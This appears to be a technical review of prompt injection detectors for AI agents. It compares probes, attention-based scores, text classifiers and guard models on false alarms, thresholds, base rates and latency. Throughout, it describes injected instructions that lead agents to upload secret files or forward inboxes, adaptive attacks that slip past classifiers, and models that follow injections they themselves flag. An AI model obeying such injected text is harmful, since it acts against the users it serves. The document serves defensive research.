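Attention Tracker's 0.949 seems inconsistent with the average of 0.57 that Kawasaki and Lee measured on AgentDojo. Part of the difference may come from the share of attacks that succeed. Kale and Vishwanath report that agents carried out the attacker's task in 9 to 30% of AgentDojo runs with one attack template, so most of those injections failed.

If Attention Tracker separated AgentDojo's attacks as well as it separated Gupta and Tembey's, attack success rates of 9 to 30% would give an overall AUROC of 0.71 to 0.77 with the Qwen figures and 0.66 to 0.71 with the Gemma figures. Both ranges are below 0.949 but still well above 0.57, so the mix of attacks can't be the whole explanation.

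The harmless inputs probably account for much of the rest. Gupta and Tembey put every input into the same simple format, so a shift in attention is easier to see there than in AgentDojo's varied tool results.

Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a result between these two when they ran Attention Tracker on Gemma-2-9B with emails that contained automatically optimized attacks. At a false positive rate of 10%, it caught 87% of the attacks generated with one method and 69% of those generated with another. This suggests that the detector can work on email agents when the attacks are strong, though far from perfectly. A more direct test would be to split AgentDojo's own attacks by whether they succeeded.

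### Predicting success directly

Gupta and Tembey compare attacks with harmless inputs, so their figures don't directly measure how well a score separates successful attacks from failed ones. Qin and colleagues measured this with BASIS. Its presence score detected injections perfectly but was much worse at predicting their success (AUROC 0.707) than the probe trained on outcomes (0.953).

The training labels matter more than having two probes. Qin and colleagues also trained a single probe with successful attacks labeled positive and everything else negative, and it reached 0.949. In their sentiment classification test, 100 training examples were enough for an AUROC above 0.95.

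The two probes in BASIS also read the model at different depths. For a summarization task on Mistral-Nemo, the presence probe used 7 attention heads, mostly in the early layers, while the success probe used 149, mostly in the middle and late layers. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) found a similar order in Qwen3-4B. A probe could detect an attack from the early layers, but interventions before layer 19 had almost no effect on whether the model complied, and the effect peaked at layer 24. Those attacks came directly from the user, so the result is only indirect evidence about injections in retrieved data.

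How a model represents the source of a text also predicts whether an attack will succeed. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained probes to estimate whether a model treats a token as coming from the user, a tool or another source. They put identical web text between the markers for each role, so the probes couldn't rely on its content. When they applied the probes to ordinary user messages placed in a tool result, four open-weight models still represented the text as 76 to 88% user text on average.

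Ye and colleagues then ran 1,000 attacks that used the same injected instruction, which told an agent to upload a secret file, but varied the text around it. The attack success rate was 2% in the group with the least resemblance to user text, as measured by the probes, and 70% in the group with the most. In a second experiment with 626 attacks of another type, a similar measure of confusion separated groups with success rates of 9% and 90%.

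The first result is especially useful because differences in the attacker's goal can't explain it. But a strong trend across groups of attacks doesn't show that the role probe would make a good detector. Harmless emails can also sound like a user's request, and the experiment includes no false positive rate for them. In Gupta and Tembey's comparison, the role probe scored only 0.802 to 0.822 on successful attacks, although their version measured resemblance to system instructions instead of user text.

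### Text classifiers and the attacks that work

A classifier that reads only the text has no information about the model that will receive that text, so it may miss successful and failed attacks about equally often. Biswas (2026) tested this in *Confidently Wrong* with ProtectAI's classifier and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each classifier's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts in deepset, then used the same thresholds on 210 injections in emails and tables. Without a classifier, 41% of the injections worked on Qwen2.5-7B and 43% on Qwen2.5-3B.

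The table shows the results for the larger model. The miss rates on all attacks are calculated from the paper's counts.

| | ProtectAI | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt Guard 2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, of all attacks | 68% | 56% | 95% |
| Missed, of successful attacks | 64% | 60% | 97% |
| Success rate of missed attacks | 38% | 44% | 42% |
| Success rate of caught attacks | 46% | 37% | 27% |
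| Residual ASR | 26% | 25% | 40% |

All three classifiers let through most of the attacks that worked without them. Missed attacks succeeded about as often as caught ones would have, so multiplying the original success rate by the overall miss rate gives an estimate close to the actual residual attack success rate here. For ProtectAI, the estimate is 28% and the actual rate is 26%.

The data are too sparse to rule out a moderate difference in success rate between missed and caught attacks. For ProtectAI, the 95% interval is 31 to 46% for missed attacks and 34 to 58% for caught ones. The smallest classifier caught only 11 attacks. Many of the successful attacks did little harm, such as making the model answer in another language or with emoji.

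When the classifiers missed an attack, they usually gave it a less than 1% probability of being one. Biswas points out that this is partly because the thresholds were low, at 0.4 to 2.8% depending on the classifier, and a missed attack had to score below them. But the average score of missed attacks was even lower, at about 0.1 to 0.7%. An application that sends only uncertain cases for a second check would therefore let most of these attacks through without one.

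In an adaptive test, the miss rates of two classifiers rose to 87% and 99%, but the attacks also became less effective. About one in six attacks both passed the classifier and worked.

### Models that flag an injection and still follow it

A language model's own judgment of whether a page contains an injection is a different kind of signal. In BrowseSafe++, Chen and colleagues looked at the injections that models followed and found that the same models flagged 74.15% of them when asked to check the pages in a separate run.

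For example, Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy and false positive rate imply that it flagged about 98% of attacked pages in Markdown, the format used for this comparison, but it still followed about a fifth of the injections. Llama 3.1 8B flagged only about 16% of attacked pages, and on 18.95% it both missed and followed the injection.

The 74.15% can also be read as a true positive rate on successful attacks. If each model had first checked the page in a separate call, and the application had blocked every flagged page, only about a quarter of the successful attacks would have remained. The residual ASR would have been at most about 2% for Sonnet 5, which missed very few attacks, and about 19% for Llama. But Sonnet 5 also flagged 21% of harmless pages. These figures are for attacks that didn't adapt to the check.

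The original success rate in the formula depends heavily on how a test defines success. In this comparison, GPT-5.4 judged whether a model's answer or tool calls followed the injection, and by that measure Sonnet 5 followed it on at least 19.74% of pages. In Chen and colleagues' other test, a program checked whether each attack met a predefined goal, and unmodified injections succeeded on only 2.05% of Sonnet 5's tasks. A detection rate from the first test can't be combined with a success rate from the second.

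### Whether to flag every attack

If a model would ignore an injection anyway, blocking the input doesn't protect the user and stops the model from completing their task. Qin and colleagues measure how often this happens as the share of failed attacks that a guard blocks. The ordinary false positive rate leaves out these cases because it counts only inputs without an injection.

Blocking every injection becomes less useful as models and prompts become more resistant. When Qin and colleagues used prompts that repeated the task and added explicit safety instructions, Qwen3-8B resisted all 500 attacks on sentiment classification. Attention Tracker still blocked every one, so its true positive rate was 100% even though none of the attacks would have succeeded. BASIS blocked at most 0.2%. Blocking every injection also lets an attacker easily make a page or document unusable by adding an injection,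 even one that no model would follow.

How much this matters depends on the harm an attack can do. With the basic prompt, Attention Tracker blocked all 322 failed attacks, while BASIS blocked only about 40 but also let through 8 successful ones. Attention Tracker would therefore block about 35 extra tasks for each additional successful attack it prevented. That is probably worthwhile if a successful attack forwards someone's inbox, but not if it only changes the label on a film review.

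More generally, if $p$ is the chance that the model will follow an injection, $C$ the cost of a blocked task and $H$ the harm of a successful attack, blocking is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{C}{H}$$

If forwarding a user's inbox to an attacker is 100 times as bad as failing to produce a summary, the application should block any input with more than a 1% chance of being a successful attack. At that threshold, a detector that predicts whether an attack will succeed has to flag nearly everything flagged by a detector of any injection, successful or not, unless its predictions are extremely reliable.

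A probe's predictions of whether an attack will succeed may not be reliable for long. Success depends on the model and its prompt, so an update to either can make the predictions out of date, whereas an injection is present no matter which model reads it. Agents make prediction harder, because an instruction that an agent ignores at one step stays in the conversation and could influence a later step. In the hardest adaptive test of BASIS, the attack success rate without a guard rose from 10% to 90%, and the share of successful attacks that BASIS caught fell from 94% to 73%.

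A failed attack is also useful evidence. It shows that a sender or website is hostile, and the next attempt may work.

An application can keep that evidence without blocking every task. It could record all suspected injections, warn the operator about repeated attempts from the same source, and block only the injections the model seems likely to follow. DriftNet's labels would support this, because Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained it to mark resisted injections separately from hijacked steps.

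The choice also matters less if the guard can remove the injected text and let the task continue, as PromptArmor does. Acting on a failed attack then does little harm, as long as the guard removes nothing the user needs. Predicting whether an attack will succeed is most valuable when the guard can only reject the whole input.

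## False alarms, thresholds and rare attacks

Nearly everything an agent reads is harmless, so even a detector that seldom misjudges harmless text can raise far more false alarms than real ones. The number of false alarms depends on the detector's threshold, which AUROC does not specify.

### A perfect ranking with a bad threshold

In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested Attention Tracker and the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard on two sets of tasks. The first set, Open-Prompt-Injection, supplied 700 clean texts and 4,900 attacked ones. They built the second, MMLU-PI, from a multiple-choice exam for language models, and it supplied 200 clean texts and 1,000 attacked ones.

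| Detector and test set | AUROC | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker, Open-Prompt-Injection | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| Attention Tracker, MMLU-PI | 1.00 | 0% | 69% |
| Prompt Guard, Open-Prompt-Injection | 0.92 | 89% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard, MMLU-PI | 0.75 | 84% | 0% |

On MMLU-PI, Attention Tracker had a near-perfect AUROC but still missed 69% of the attacks. This can happen because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the threshold. Suppose three clean exam questions have focus scores of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, and three attacked ones have 0.60, 0.55 and 0.45. The AUROC is 1, but a threshold of 0.50 misses two of the three attacks. Any threshold between 0.60 and 0.80 would separate the two groups, but the operator has to find it before the attacks arrive, and the right range may differ for other kinds of text.

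Prompt Guard had the opposite problem and flagged nearly everything. A stricter threshold would have reduced its false alarms but also missed some attacks, because its scores for clean and attacked texts overlap. PIShield seems easier to set up, since Zou and colleagues found a range of thresholds that kept both of its error rates low on all their test sets. In Jia and colleagues' study, Attention Tracker did considerably worse under adaptive attack.

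A detector can also have a high AUROC and still be useless at the false positive rates an operator would accept. Suppose 1% of harmless inputs get higher suspicion scores than every attack, and the other 99% get lower scores than every attack. The AUROC is 0.99. But to get an FPR below 1%, the operator has to set the threshold above the scores of some of those harmless inputs, and therefore above the score of every attack, so the detector catches nothing.

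*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) compares detectors at a fixed false positive rate of 0.1%. At that rate, the best earlier detector in the test, the first Prompt Guard, caught 9.4% of attacks. The paper's own detector caught 65.3%, but it had the advantage of being trained on a separate part of the same benchmark. By contrast, researchers at Google DeepMind allowed a false positive rate of 10% when they ran Attention Tracker on emails with Gemma-2-9B, which would mean 100,000 false alarms for every million harmless emails.

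Another common way to choose a threshold is to maximize the F1 score on a set of labelled examples. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) did this for a DeBERTa classifier that they trained five times, changing only the random seed. The best thresholds were 0.01, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444 and 0.904, although the five versions had almost the same F1 score, about 0.988. The classifier gives most texts a score close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold changes few decisions on ordinary test data, which makes F1 a poor guide to where to set it.

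An operator can instead run the detector on harmless inputs from their own application and set the threshold so that only the permitted share of them score above it. This takes a lot of data. With 1,000 harmless inputs and a target false alarm rate of 0.1%, the threshold depends on the one or two highest scores, so a single unusual email could change it substantially.

### When attacks are rare

Suppose a company's agents read a million tool results a day, and 100 of them contain an injection. A detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% raises 90 real alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. With an FPR of 0.1%, it raises about 1,000 false alarms, and about 8% of all its alarms are real.

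In general, if $\pi$ is the share of inputs that contain an injection, the share of alarms that are real (the precision) is

$$\frac{\pi \times TPR}{\pi \times TPR + (1-\pi) \times FPR}$$

The table shows this share for a TPR of 90%.

| Injected inputs | FPR 1% | FPR 0.1% | FPR 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 47% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |

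Catching more attacks barely raises the share of alarms that are real. If the company's detector caught all 100 injections at an FPR of 1%, that share would only rise from 0.9% to 1.0%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made the same argument about systems that detect break-ins to computer networks, and concluded that the false alarm rate limits their performance.

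Test sets usually contain a much higher proportion of attacks than real traffic does, which makes alarms look more reliable than they would be in use. Shire and Kim calculated that their DeBERTa classifier's precision was 89.3% when one in ten inputs was an injection and 7.0% when one in a thousand was.

It is unclear which row of the table is closest to reality. Chen and colleagues found injections in 5.3% of the webpages they checked, but every page they checked had already looked suspicious. The rate also differs between applications. Jacob and colleagues point out that someone typing into an ordinary chatbot is unlikely to attack themselves, so a model provider that screens all its traffic would see a lower rate of attacks than a company that screens only the emails its agents read. The rate can also jump if an attacker targets one company.

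Many correct alarms prevent no harm, because the model would have ignored the injection. Suppose 2% of the company's 100 injections would succeed, which is about the average for unmodified injections in Chen and colleagues' tests. If the detector catches those as often as the others, about one alarm in 5,600 stops a successful attack. If each alarm blocks a task, blocking is worthwhile only if a successful attack is more than 5,600 times as bad as a blocked task. A stolen inbox may be that bad, but a misleading summary is very unlikely to be.

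### False alarms over a whole run

An agent reads many tool results during one task, and each is another chance for a false alarm. If the FPR is $f$ per step and the errors are independent, the share of harmless runs with at least one false alarm after $n$ steps is

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

If a detector has a false positive rate of 1% per step and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a benign 20-step run is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Keeping the rate for the whole run at 1% would require a false positive rate of about 0.05% per step.

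False alarms are probably not independent. If the same company newsletter triggers an alarm every time the agent rereads it, the alarms fall in fewer runs, and the share of affected runs could be as low as 1%. The share reaches its maximum of 20% only if every false alarm falls in a different run.

Short test runs make this problem look smaller. An AgentDojo task averages about 3.5 steps, so an FPR of 1% per step would affect about 3% of harmless runs. In AgentDyn, where tasks average 7.1 steps, the same rate would affect about 7%.

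Small tests also can't establish that a detector has a low FPR. IntentGuard raised no false alarms in AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks, but a detector with a true rate of 3% per task would have about a 5% chance of the same result (0.97⁹⁷ ≈ 0.05). As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the rate after $n$ harmless tests without a false alarm is $3/n$, at 95% confidence. Supporting a claim of 0.1% would therefore take about 3,000 such tests, and the claim would apply only to tasks like those tested.

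### Trigger words

Some false alarms happen because detectors react to single words. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) gives the example of a programmer who asks whether they can ignore a warning in their code. ProtectAI's classifier put most of its attention on the word "ignore" and labelled the question an injection.

Li and Liu built a test set called NotInject to measure this kind of over-blocking. They ranked words by frequency in attacks and, separately, in harmless prompts, then looked for words that ranked much higher in attacks. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words, which left 113 trigger words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, a third with one trigger word, a third with two and a third with three, and the team checked every sentence by hand.

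The table gives the share of texts that each detector flagged. The ordinary harmless texts and the attacks come from other public test sets.

| Detector | NotInject | Ordinary harmless texts | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, first version | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI's classifier | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
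| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

Prompt Guard flagged all but three of the 339 harmless sentences in NotInject. A detector that never flags anything would get a perfect score on NotInject, so the score means little without the share of attacks caught. Llama Guard 3, a general safety model from Meta, did best on NotInject but missed more than 70% of the attacks.

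Li and Liu trained their classifier, InjecGuard, to rely less on trigger words. They first trained a classifier on ordinary data, then gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the classifier flagged revealed a bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences containing random combinations of the flagged tokens, added these to the training data, and trained a new classifier from scratch.

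This lowered the share of NotInject sentences that the classifier flagged from 35.7% to 12.7%, and slightly raised the share of attacks it caught, from 76.0% to 77.4%. Continuing to train the old classifier on the new data only lowered the share of NotInject sentences flagged to 31.9%. An existing method for reducing shortcuts lowered it to 13.3%, but the classifier then caught only 65.5% of the attacks.

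Part of the bias came from an attempt to catch more attacks. Before applying the remedy, Li and Liu had added examples of injections in 17 formats, such as emails and tables. This raised the share of attacks caught from 70.2% to 76.0%, but also raised the share of NotInject sentences flagged from 24.8% to 35.7%.

Li and Liu stress that the remedy needs no special dataset of harmless sentences with trigger words. But GPT-4o-mini wrote both the new training sentences and the test sentences, each with one to three suspicious words, so the two sets are probably very similar. InjecGuard also still flags 14.3% of the ordinary harmless texts, slightly more than ProtectAI's classifier. *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the method under a new name, reports a similar overall gain.

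### Harmless questions about security

PIDS-Bench tests whether this kind of remedy also works on prompts that people actually wrote. Its set of difficult harmless prompts includes 872 from three public collections, chosen because they mention topics such as security, system prompts or model behaviour. Shire and Kim wrote the other 600, which include explanations of attacks and requests for help with safety rules. In an audit of 200 prompts, two people disagreed only once on whether a prompt was harmless.

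The DeBERTa classifier with an F1 score of 0.988 had an AUROC of 0.998, but it wrongly flagged 31.4% of the public prompts and 48.1% of the written ones. Changing the threshold can't solve this. In one version of the classifier, 32.1% of the difficult prompts scored at least 0.9, so it was confident about most of its mistakes. Across five training runs, the lowest average FPR on the public prompts was 22.6% when the F1 score was kept at 0.95 or above.

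Shire and Kim then added 419 harmless security-related examples to the training data. The classifier flagged 0.1% of the written prompts, down from 48.1%, but it still flagged 31.0% of the public prompts, down from 31.4%. Using 100, 200 or 300 examples instead made no clear difference. The classifier probably learned to recognise the style of the added examples, which resembled the written prompts. Shire and Kim didn't try adding examples from public collections, which might work better.

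Prompts worded like instructions caused more false alarms. The classifier flagged 59.1% of the public prompts that asked the model to play a role, imagine a situation or run something, compared with 24.7% of the rest. Formatting also had a large effect. When Shire and Kim put difficult harmless prompts into JSON resembling a tool's output, surrounded them with other text or added an official-sounding opening, the average false positive rate was 81.1%.

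Three of the four ready-made detectors in the study flagged fewer of the difficult harmless prompts but missed more attacks. At their default thresholds, ProtectAI's classifier flagged 21.6% of these prompts and caught 85.8% of the attacks in the main test, while Prompt Guard 2 flagged 15.2% and caught 36.9%. The fourth, the DeBERTa-PI classifier, caught 94.4% of the attacks but flagged 80.4% of the difficult prompts.

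Shire and Kim deliberately chose prompts that are easy to mistake for attacks, so these figures aren't estimates of the FPR in normal use. They matter most for applications where such text is common, like an assistant for a security team. The study covers only detectors that read the text, so it doesn't show how Attention Tracker or a hidden-state probe would do on the same prompts.

### Ordinary webpages

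Webpages are full of harmless instructions, such as button labels, help texts and requests to log in. BrowseSafe++ measures how often detectors mistake them for attacks. Its test set has 9,175 pairs, each containing the same page with and without an injection. Chen and colleagues gave detectors the text of each page in three formats: HTML, Markdown and the accessibility tree, a simplified outline that screen readers use.

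The table gives the range over the three formats. The share of attacked pages caught is calculated from each detector's accuracy and FPR.

| Detector | Clean pages flagged | Attacked pages caught |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 1.4–7.4% | 92–98% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.8–4.8% | 77–80% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.8–15.1% | 96–97% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.1–21.2% | 97–98% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21.0–27.6% | 98–99% |
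| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.9–71.1% | 94–98% |

GPT-6 Astra has a higher F1 score than Opus 5.5 in every format, but half the pages in this test contain an attack. If only one page in 10,000 did, about one in 500 of Opus 5.5's alarms on Markdown pages would be real, compared with about one in 1,600 of GPT-6 Astra's. An operator who has to deal with every alarm might therefore prefer Opus 5.5, even though it misses more than a fifth of the attacks.

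Even Opus 5.5 would often raise a false alarm during a long browsing task. At its lowest false alarm rate, 3.77% per page, an agent that reads 20 harmless pages would have about a 54% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent.

Refusals can have the same effect as false alarms. Claude Fable 5.1 declined to judge 25 to 30% of all pages. It flagged 6.5 to 8.8% of the clean pages it did judge, but its false positive rate rises to 20–24% if every refusal counts as a flag.

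The wording of the detection prompt probably matters a lot for these models. Before the test, every clean page had passed a check, apparently by Claude Sonnet 5, that it was harmless in every format. Yet Sonnet 5 flagged more than a fifth of these pages when given the benchmark's standard detection prompt. The rates in the table therefore apply to each model only with this prompt, and a better prompt might lower them.

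BrowseSafe-Guard is a small model that Chen and colleagues trained on other pairs from the same collection. Besides learning to classify each page, it learns to give the attacked page a higher score than its clean copy. If $f(x^+)$ and $f(x^-)$ are the two scores and $m$ is the desired gap between them, training adds a penalty that grows with

$$m - f(x^+) + f(x^-)$$

If the desired gap is 2, subtracting the actual gap from it gives −1 for scores of 3 and 0, and 1.5 for scores of 3 and 2.5. The first pair gets a small penalty and the second a larger one. Both pages have the same topic, layout and harmless instructions, so the classifier can widen the gap only by relying on the injection. The results are promising, but the training and test pages come from the same source and went through the same rewriting process, so the false positive rate may be higher on other websites.

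### Instructions that the agent needs

A false alarm does the most damage when the flagged text contains an instruction that the agent needs, as in every AgentDyn task. The table shows the results when Li and colleagues put three text classifiers in front of a GPT-4o agent.

| Guard | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
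| ProtectAI's classifier | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |

ProtectAI's classifier has the lowest attack success rate in the table, but mostly because the agent could complete hardly any tasks with it. Results were similar with other models. When not under attack, agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 52% and 60% of the tasks with no guard, but only about 2% with ProtectAI's classifier and about 12% with PIGuard. PIGuard was trained not to flag text merely for containing trigger words, but this evidently didn't teach it to recognise a useful instruction in a tool result.

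Prompt Guard 2 flags explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, so it let helpful instructions through. The agent completed slightly more tasks with it than without a guard, though with only 60 tasks the difference may be due to chance. Under attack, the completion rate fell to 20.8%. When Prompt Guard 2 detects an injection, the system discards the whole tool result, including the information the user's task depends on, so a correct alarm can disrupt the task as much as a false one.

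### When a guard blocks, masks or asks

A false alarm does the most obvious harm when it leads to blocking, because the task fails or the agent has to find another way to do it. AgentDyn measures this disruption directly, but in an environment designed to contain helpful instructions. The disruption is smaller if the agent can do without the flagged text, as when a guard blocks one of ten search results.

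Masking only the suspicious passage lets the agent continue, but the user may not find out that something is missing. IntentGuard raised no false alarms in its tests, so they can't be used to measure the damage from masking a harmless passage. Researchers could measure this by removing harmless passages on purpose and counting how many tasks then fail or end with a wrong answer.

Asking the user avoids both problems, but an agent that waits for an answer can't finish a task overnight if no one is there to reply. Li and colleagues found that agents in AgentDyn often stopped to ask for confirmation, for instance before using a code from an email, and then completed far fewer tasks. The team had to instruct them to finish every task without asking.

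False alerts add up even for one person. Suppose a user's agent reads 20 tool results a day, one in 10,000 contains an injection, and the detector catches 90% of injections but also flags 1% of harmless results. In a year, the user gets about 73 false alerts and, on average, less than one real one.

People may stop reading alerts that are almost always false. According to *Intrusion Detection*, lecture slides from the University of Texas, frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore a detection system or turn it off. Jia and colleagues give a similar warning about prompt injection detectors. Both warnings are plausible, but neither source measures how quickly users stop paying attention or how often they then approve an attack.

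Users who approve requests without reading them could greatly reduce security. Suppose 40% of attacks would succeed without a guard, and the guard detects 95% of those and asks the user about each one. If users reject every detected attack, 2% of all attacks succeed. If they approve half of the detected attacks without reading, 21% succeed.

A company can have security staff review the alarms instead, but this takes a lot of work when attacks are rare. With the company's million tool results a day and an FPR of 1%, spending one minute on each alarm would take about 168 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. A slower, more accurate detector could do most of this work by checking the alarms first.

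*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in network security, where acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. It proposes policies based on waiting, which could work for an operator who wants to see whether a sender tries again but are risky when a single tool call can forward an inbox.

An agent could ask the user fewer questions by running the detector only before actions that are hard to undo, such as sending money or sharing files. If one step in 20 is such an action, the user in the example would get about four false alerts a year instead of 73. This wouldn't protect against an injection that only changes the text of a summary, because the detector wouldn't run.

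## Latency, memory and chains of detectors

An agent may have to run its detector on every tool result, so a small delay adds up. If an email assistant reads 20 messages and each check takes half a second, the user waits ten seconds longer, even if none of the messages contains an injection. The overhead can take five forms:

- Extra prefill is additional input for the model to process, such as a stand-in instruction. It is fairly quick because the model processes input tokens in parallel.
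- Extra generated tokens, such as IntentGuard's lists, are slower because the model writes them one at a time.
- Extra model calls send the text to a separate guard, which needs its own prefill and often writes a verdict.
- Extra memory limits how long an input can be and how many users one GPU can serve.
- Reruns after an alarm repeat work that the agent has already done.

### Whether attention scores come free

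Attention Tracker adds little time if the prompt already contains the real user task, but it needs much more memory. Kawasaki and Lee found that Attention Tracker and AttnDA each added at most a few milliseconds to prefill. With 2,048 input tokens, both raised peak memory from 1.7 GB to 9.6 GB, while a classifier that reads hidden states needed 2.2 GB.

The extra memory holds the attention map, the full table of attention weights. For an input of $T$ tokens, each head has a table with one row and one column per token. With $H$ heads and $b$ bytes per entry, the map takes up

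$$H \times T^2 \times b$$

bytes. Qwen2-1.5B has 336 heads, so at two bytes per entry and 2,048 tokens, its map takes up about 2.8 GB. A model with 1,024 heads, such as Llama-3-8B, needs about 8.6 GB. Kawasaki and Lee don't name the model they measured, but their increase of 7.9 GB fits one with 1,024 heads much better.

The attention map grows with the square of the input length. An input of 32,768 tokens is 16 times as long as one of 2,048, so the map for Qwen2-1.5B would be 256 times as large, or about 720 GB. An A100, a common data-centre GPU, has at most 80 GB of memory.

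Fast attention code avoids this problem by never storing the map. It works through the input in small blocks, keeps running totals for each token, and discards the weights as it goes. Attention Tracker's code needs the weights afterwards, so it can't use this method.

But the focus score depends on only one row of each table, the last input token's row. For 336 heads and 2,048 tokens, these rows take up about 1.4 MB. Their size grows only in proportion to the input length, reaching about 22 MB at 32,768 tokens.

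The model could therefore run prefill with the fast code and compute the last row separately. For that row, each head compares a vector for the last token (its query) with a vector for every token (its key). Models normally store the keys anyway because they need them to generate the response. The extra work is 2,048 comparisons per head, while the whole map takes about 2.1 million. Kawasaki and Lee suggest such a version but didn't build it, so the saving is calculated rather than measured.

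Other attention-based detectors would benefit to different degrees. AttnLocate needs one row for each token of a tool call, so a 50-token call would take about 69 MB with the same 336 heads and 2,048 tokens. The detector in *Spectral Guardrails* treats the attention between all tokens as a graph, so it needs every row.

Published times for Attention Tracker also differ. Wang and colleagues measured 1.59 seconds per input with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.106 seconds for their own PVDetector on the same model and GPU. In the PIShield tests, Attention Tracker took 0.038 seconds with the much smaller Qwen2-1.5B. These are total times, whereas Kawasaki and Lee's figure of a few milliseconds is only the time added to a prefill that the model needs anyway.

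That difference can't explain why Attention Tracker took 15 times as long as PVDetector, since both can compute their scores from a single prefill. Wang and colleagues don't break down the time, but their setup may have generated more text than the score requires, or spent time moving the attention maps out of the GPU's memory.

### What IntentGuard adds

Kang and colleagues timed only the IntentGuard step that traces each listed instruction to its source. Tracing by word overlap took 0.075 seconds for Qwen3-32B and 0.092 seconds for gpt-oss-20B. Tracing by embeddings, which requires calls to an external model, took 0.274 and 0.352 seconds. Kang and colleagues say that IntentGuard adds only a small number of reasoning tokens, but they report neither a token count nor a total delay.

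The appendix includes the added texts, which allow a rough estimate. The example of how to list instructions is more than 300 words long, and the passages that IntentGuard inserts into the model's reasoning add about 150 more. The model processes all of this as input, so it adds relatively little time.

The lists probably take longer, because the model has to write them. Suppose the user's request is 50 tokens long and the model writes 50 tokens a second. Copying the request into both lists then takes two seconds, more than 20 times as long as tracing with word overlap. Over ten steps, the lists would add 20 seconds. The delay could be shorter if the lists replace some of the reasoning the model would have written anyway.

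In recovery mode, an alarm makes the model rerun the step, which then takes about twice as long. The model can reuse its stored computation for everything before the masked text, but it has to process the rest of the input again and write new reasoning. If 1% of steps trigger an alarm, reruns add about 1% to the average time, whereas MELON runs every step twice.

IntentGuard raised no false alarms in its tests, so harmless tasks needed no reruns. An attacker could still slow an agent down by placing injections on many pages.

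### Stopping a guard model early

A guard model can be much faster if it doesn't have to write its verdict. In *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)*, Narendra (2026) runs the guard only up to a middle layer and gets the verdict by applying a linear probe to the last token's hidden state.

Narendra, who works at Microsoft, tested ESLD on four guard models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters. On average, it was 3.3 times as fast as the full guard, and its balanced accuracy was 16.4 percentage points higher. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless texts passed, so guessing gives 50%. The table shows the results for indirect injections, with times for inputs of 1,024 tokens on an A100.

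| Guard model | Accuracy, full guard | Accuracy, ESLD | Time, full guard | Time, ESLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-3 | 65% | 91% | 171 ms | 61 ms |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 50% | 91% | 365 ms | 87 ms |
| Granite-Guardian-8B | 63% | 92% | 213 ms | 56 ms |
| WildGuard-7B | 72% | 91% | 173 ms | 50 ms |

In an agent that makes 20 checks one after another, ESLD would cut the total delay with LlamaGuard-3 from 3.4 to 1.2 seconds. Part of the gain comes from choosing the shallowest layer whose accuracy is within half a point of the best. This lowered the average time from 76.6 to 68.2 ms and reduced accuracy by only about 0.1 points.

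The speed gain is easy to believe because the guard does less computation, but the accuracy gain is less convincing. It averages 29 points for indirect injections but less than 4 for direct attacks, where ESLD did slightly worse than WildGuard's own verdict. Much of the direct set consists of harmful requests, which these guards were built to detect. The indirect test compares a probe trained for the task with guards trained mostly for a different one.

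In each test, Narendra used one source of attacks and one source of harmless texts that the probe hadn't seen. But all the indirect attacks came from injection benchmarks, while the harmless texts were general prompts and emails, with no clean tool results. The probe may therefore have learned differences in style that carry over to new sources. Narendra also didn't test adaptive attacks.

A balanced accuracy of 91% means that the false alarm rate and the missed attack rate average 9%. If the two rates were equal, ESLD would flag 9% of harmless texts, which is far too many for a guard that blocks whatever it flags but could be acceptable for a first check.

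### The costs side by side

The table separates measured overheads from those that researchers only assert or leave out. The times come from different models, GPUs and input lengths, so only large differences mean much.

| Detector | Extra work | Measured | Asserted or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker, AttnDA | storing the attention map | a few ms and 7.9 GB at 2,048 tokens | saving from keeping one row |
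| Kawasaki and Lee's hidden-state classifier | storing hidden states | 0.5 GB at 2,048 tokens | delay |
| PVDetector | comparing hidden states with stored vectors | 0.106 s in total | asserted: no extra inference |
| IntentGuard | example, two lists, tracing, reruns | 0.075–0.092 s for tracing | asserted: few extra tokens; total delay missing |
| ProtectAI's classifier, Prompt Guard 2 | call to a small classifier | 0.049–0.055 s | – |
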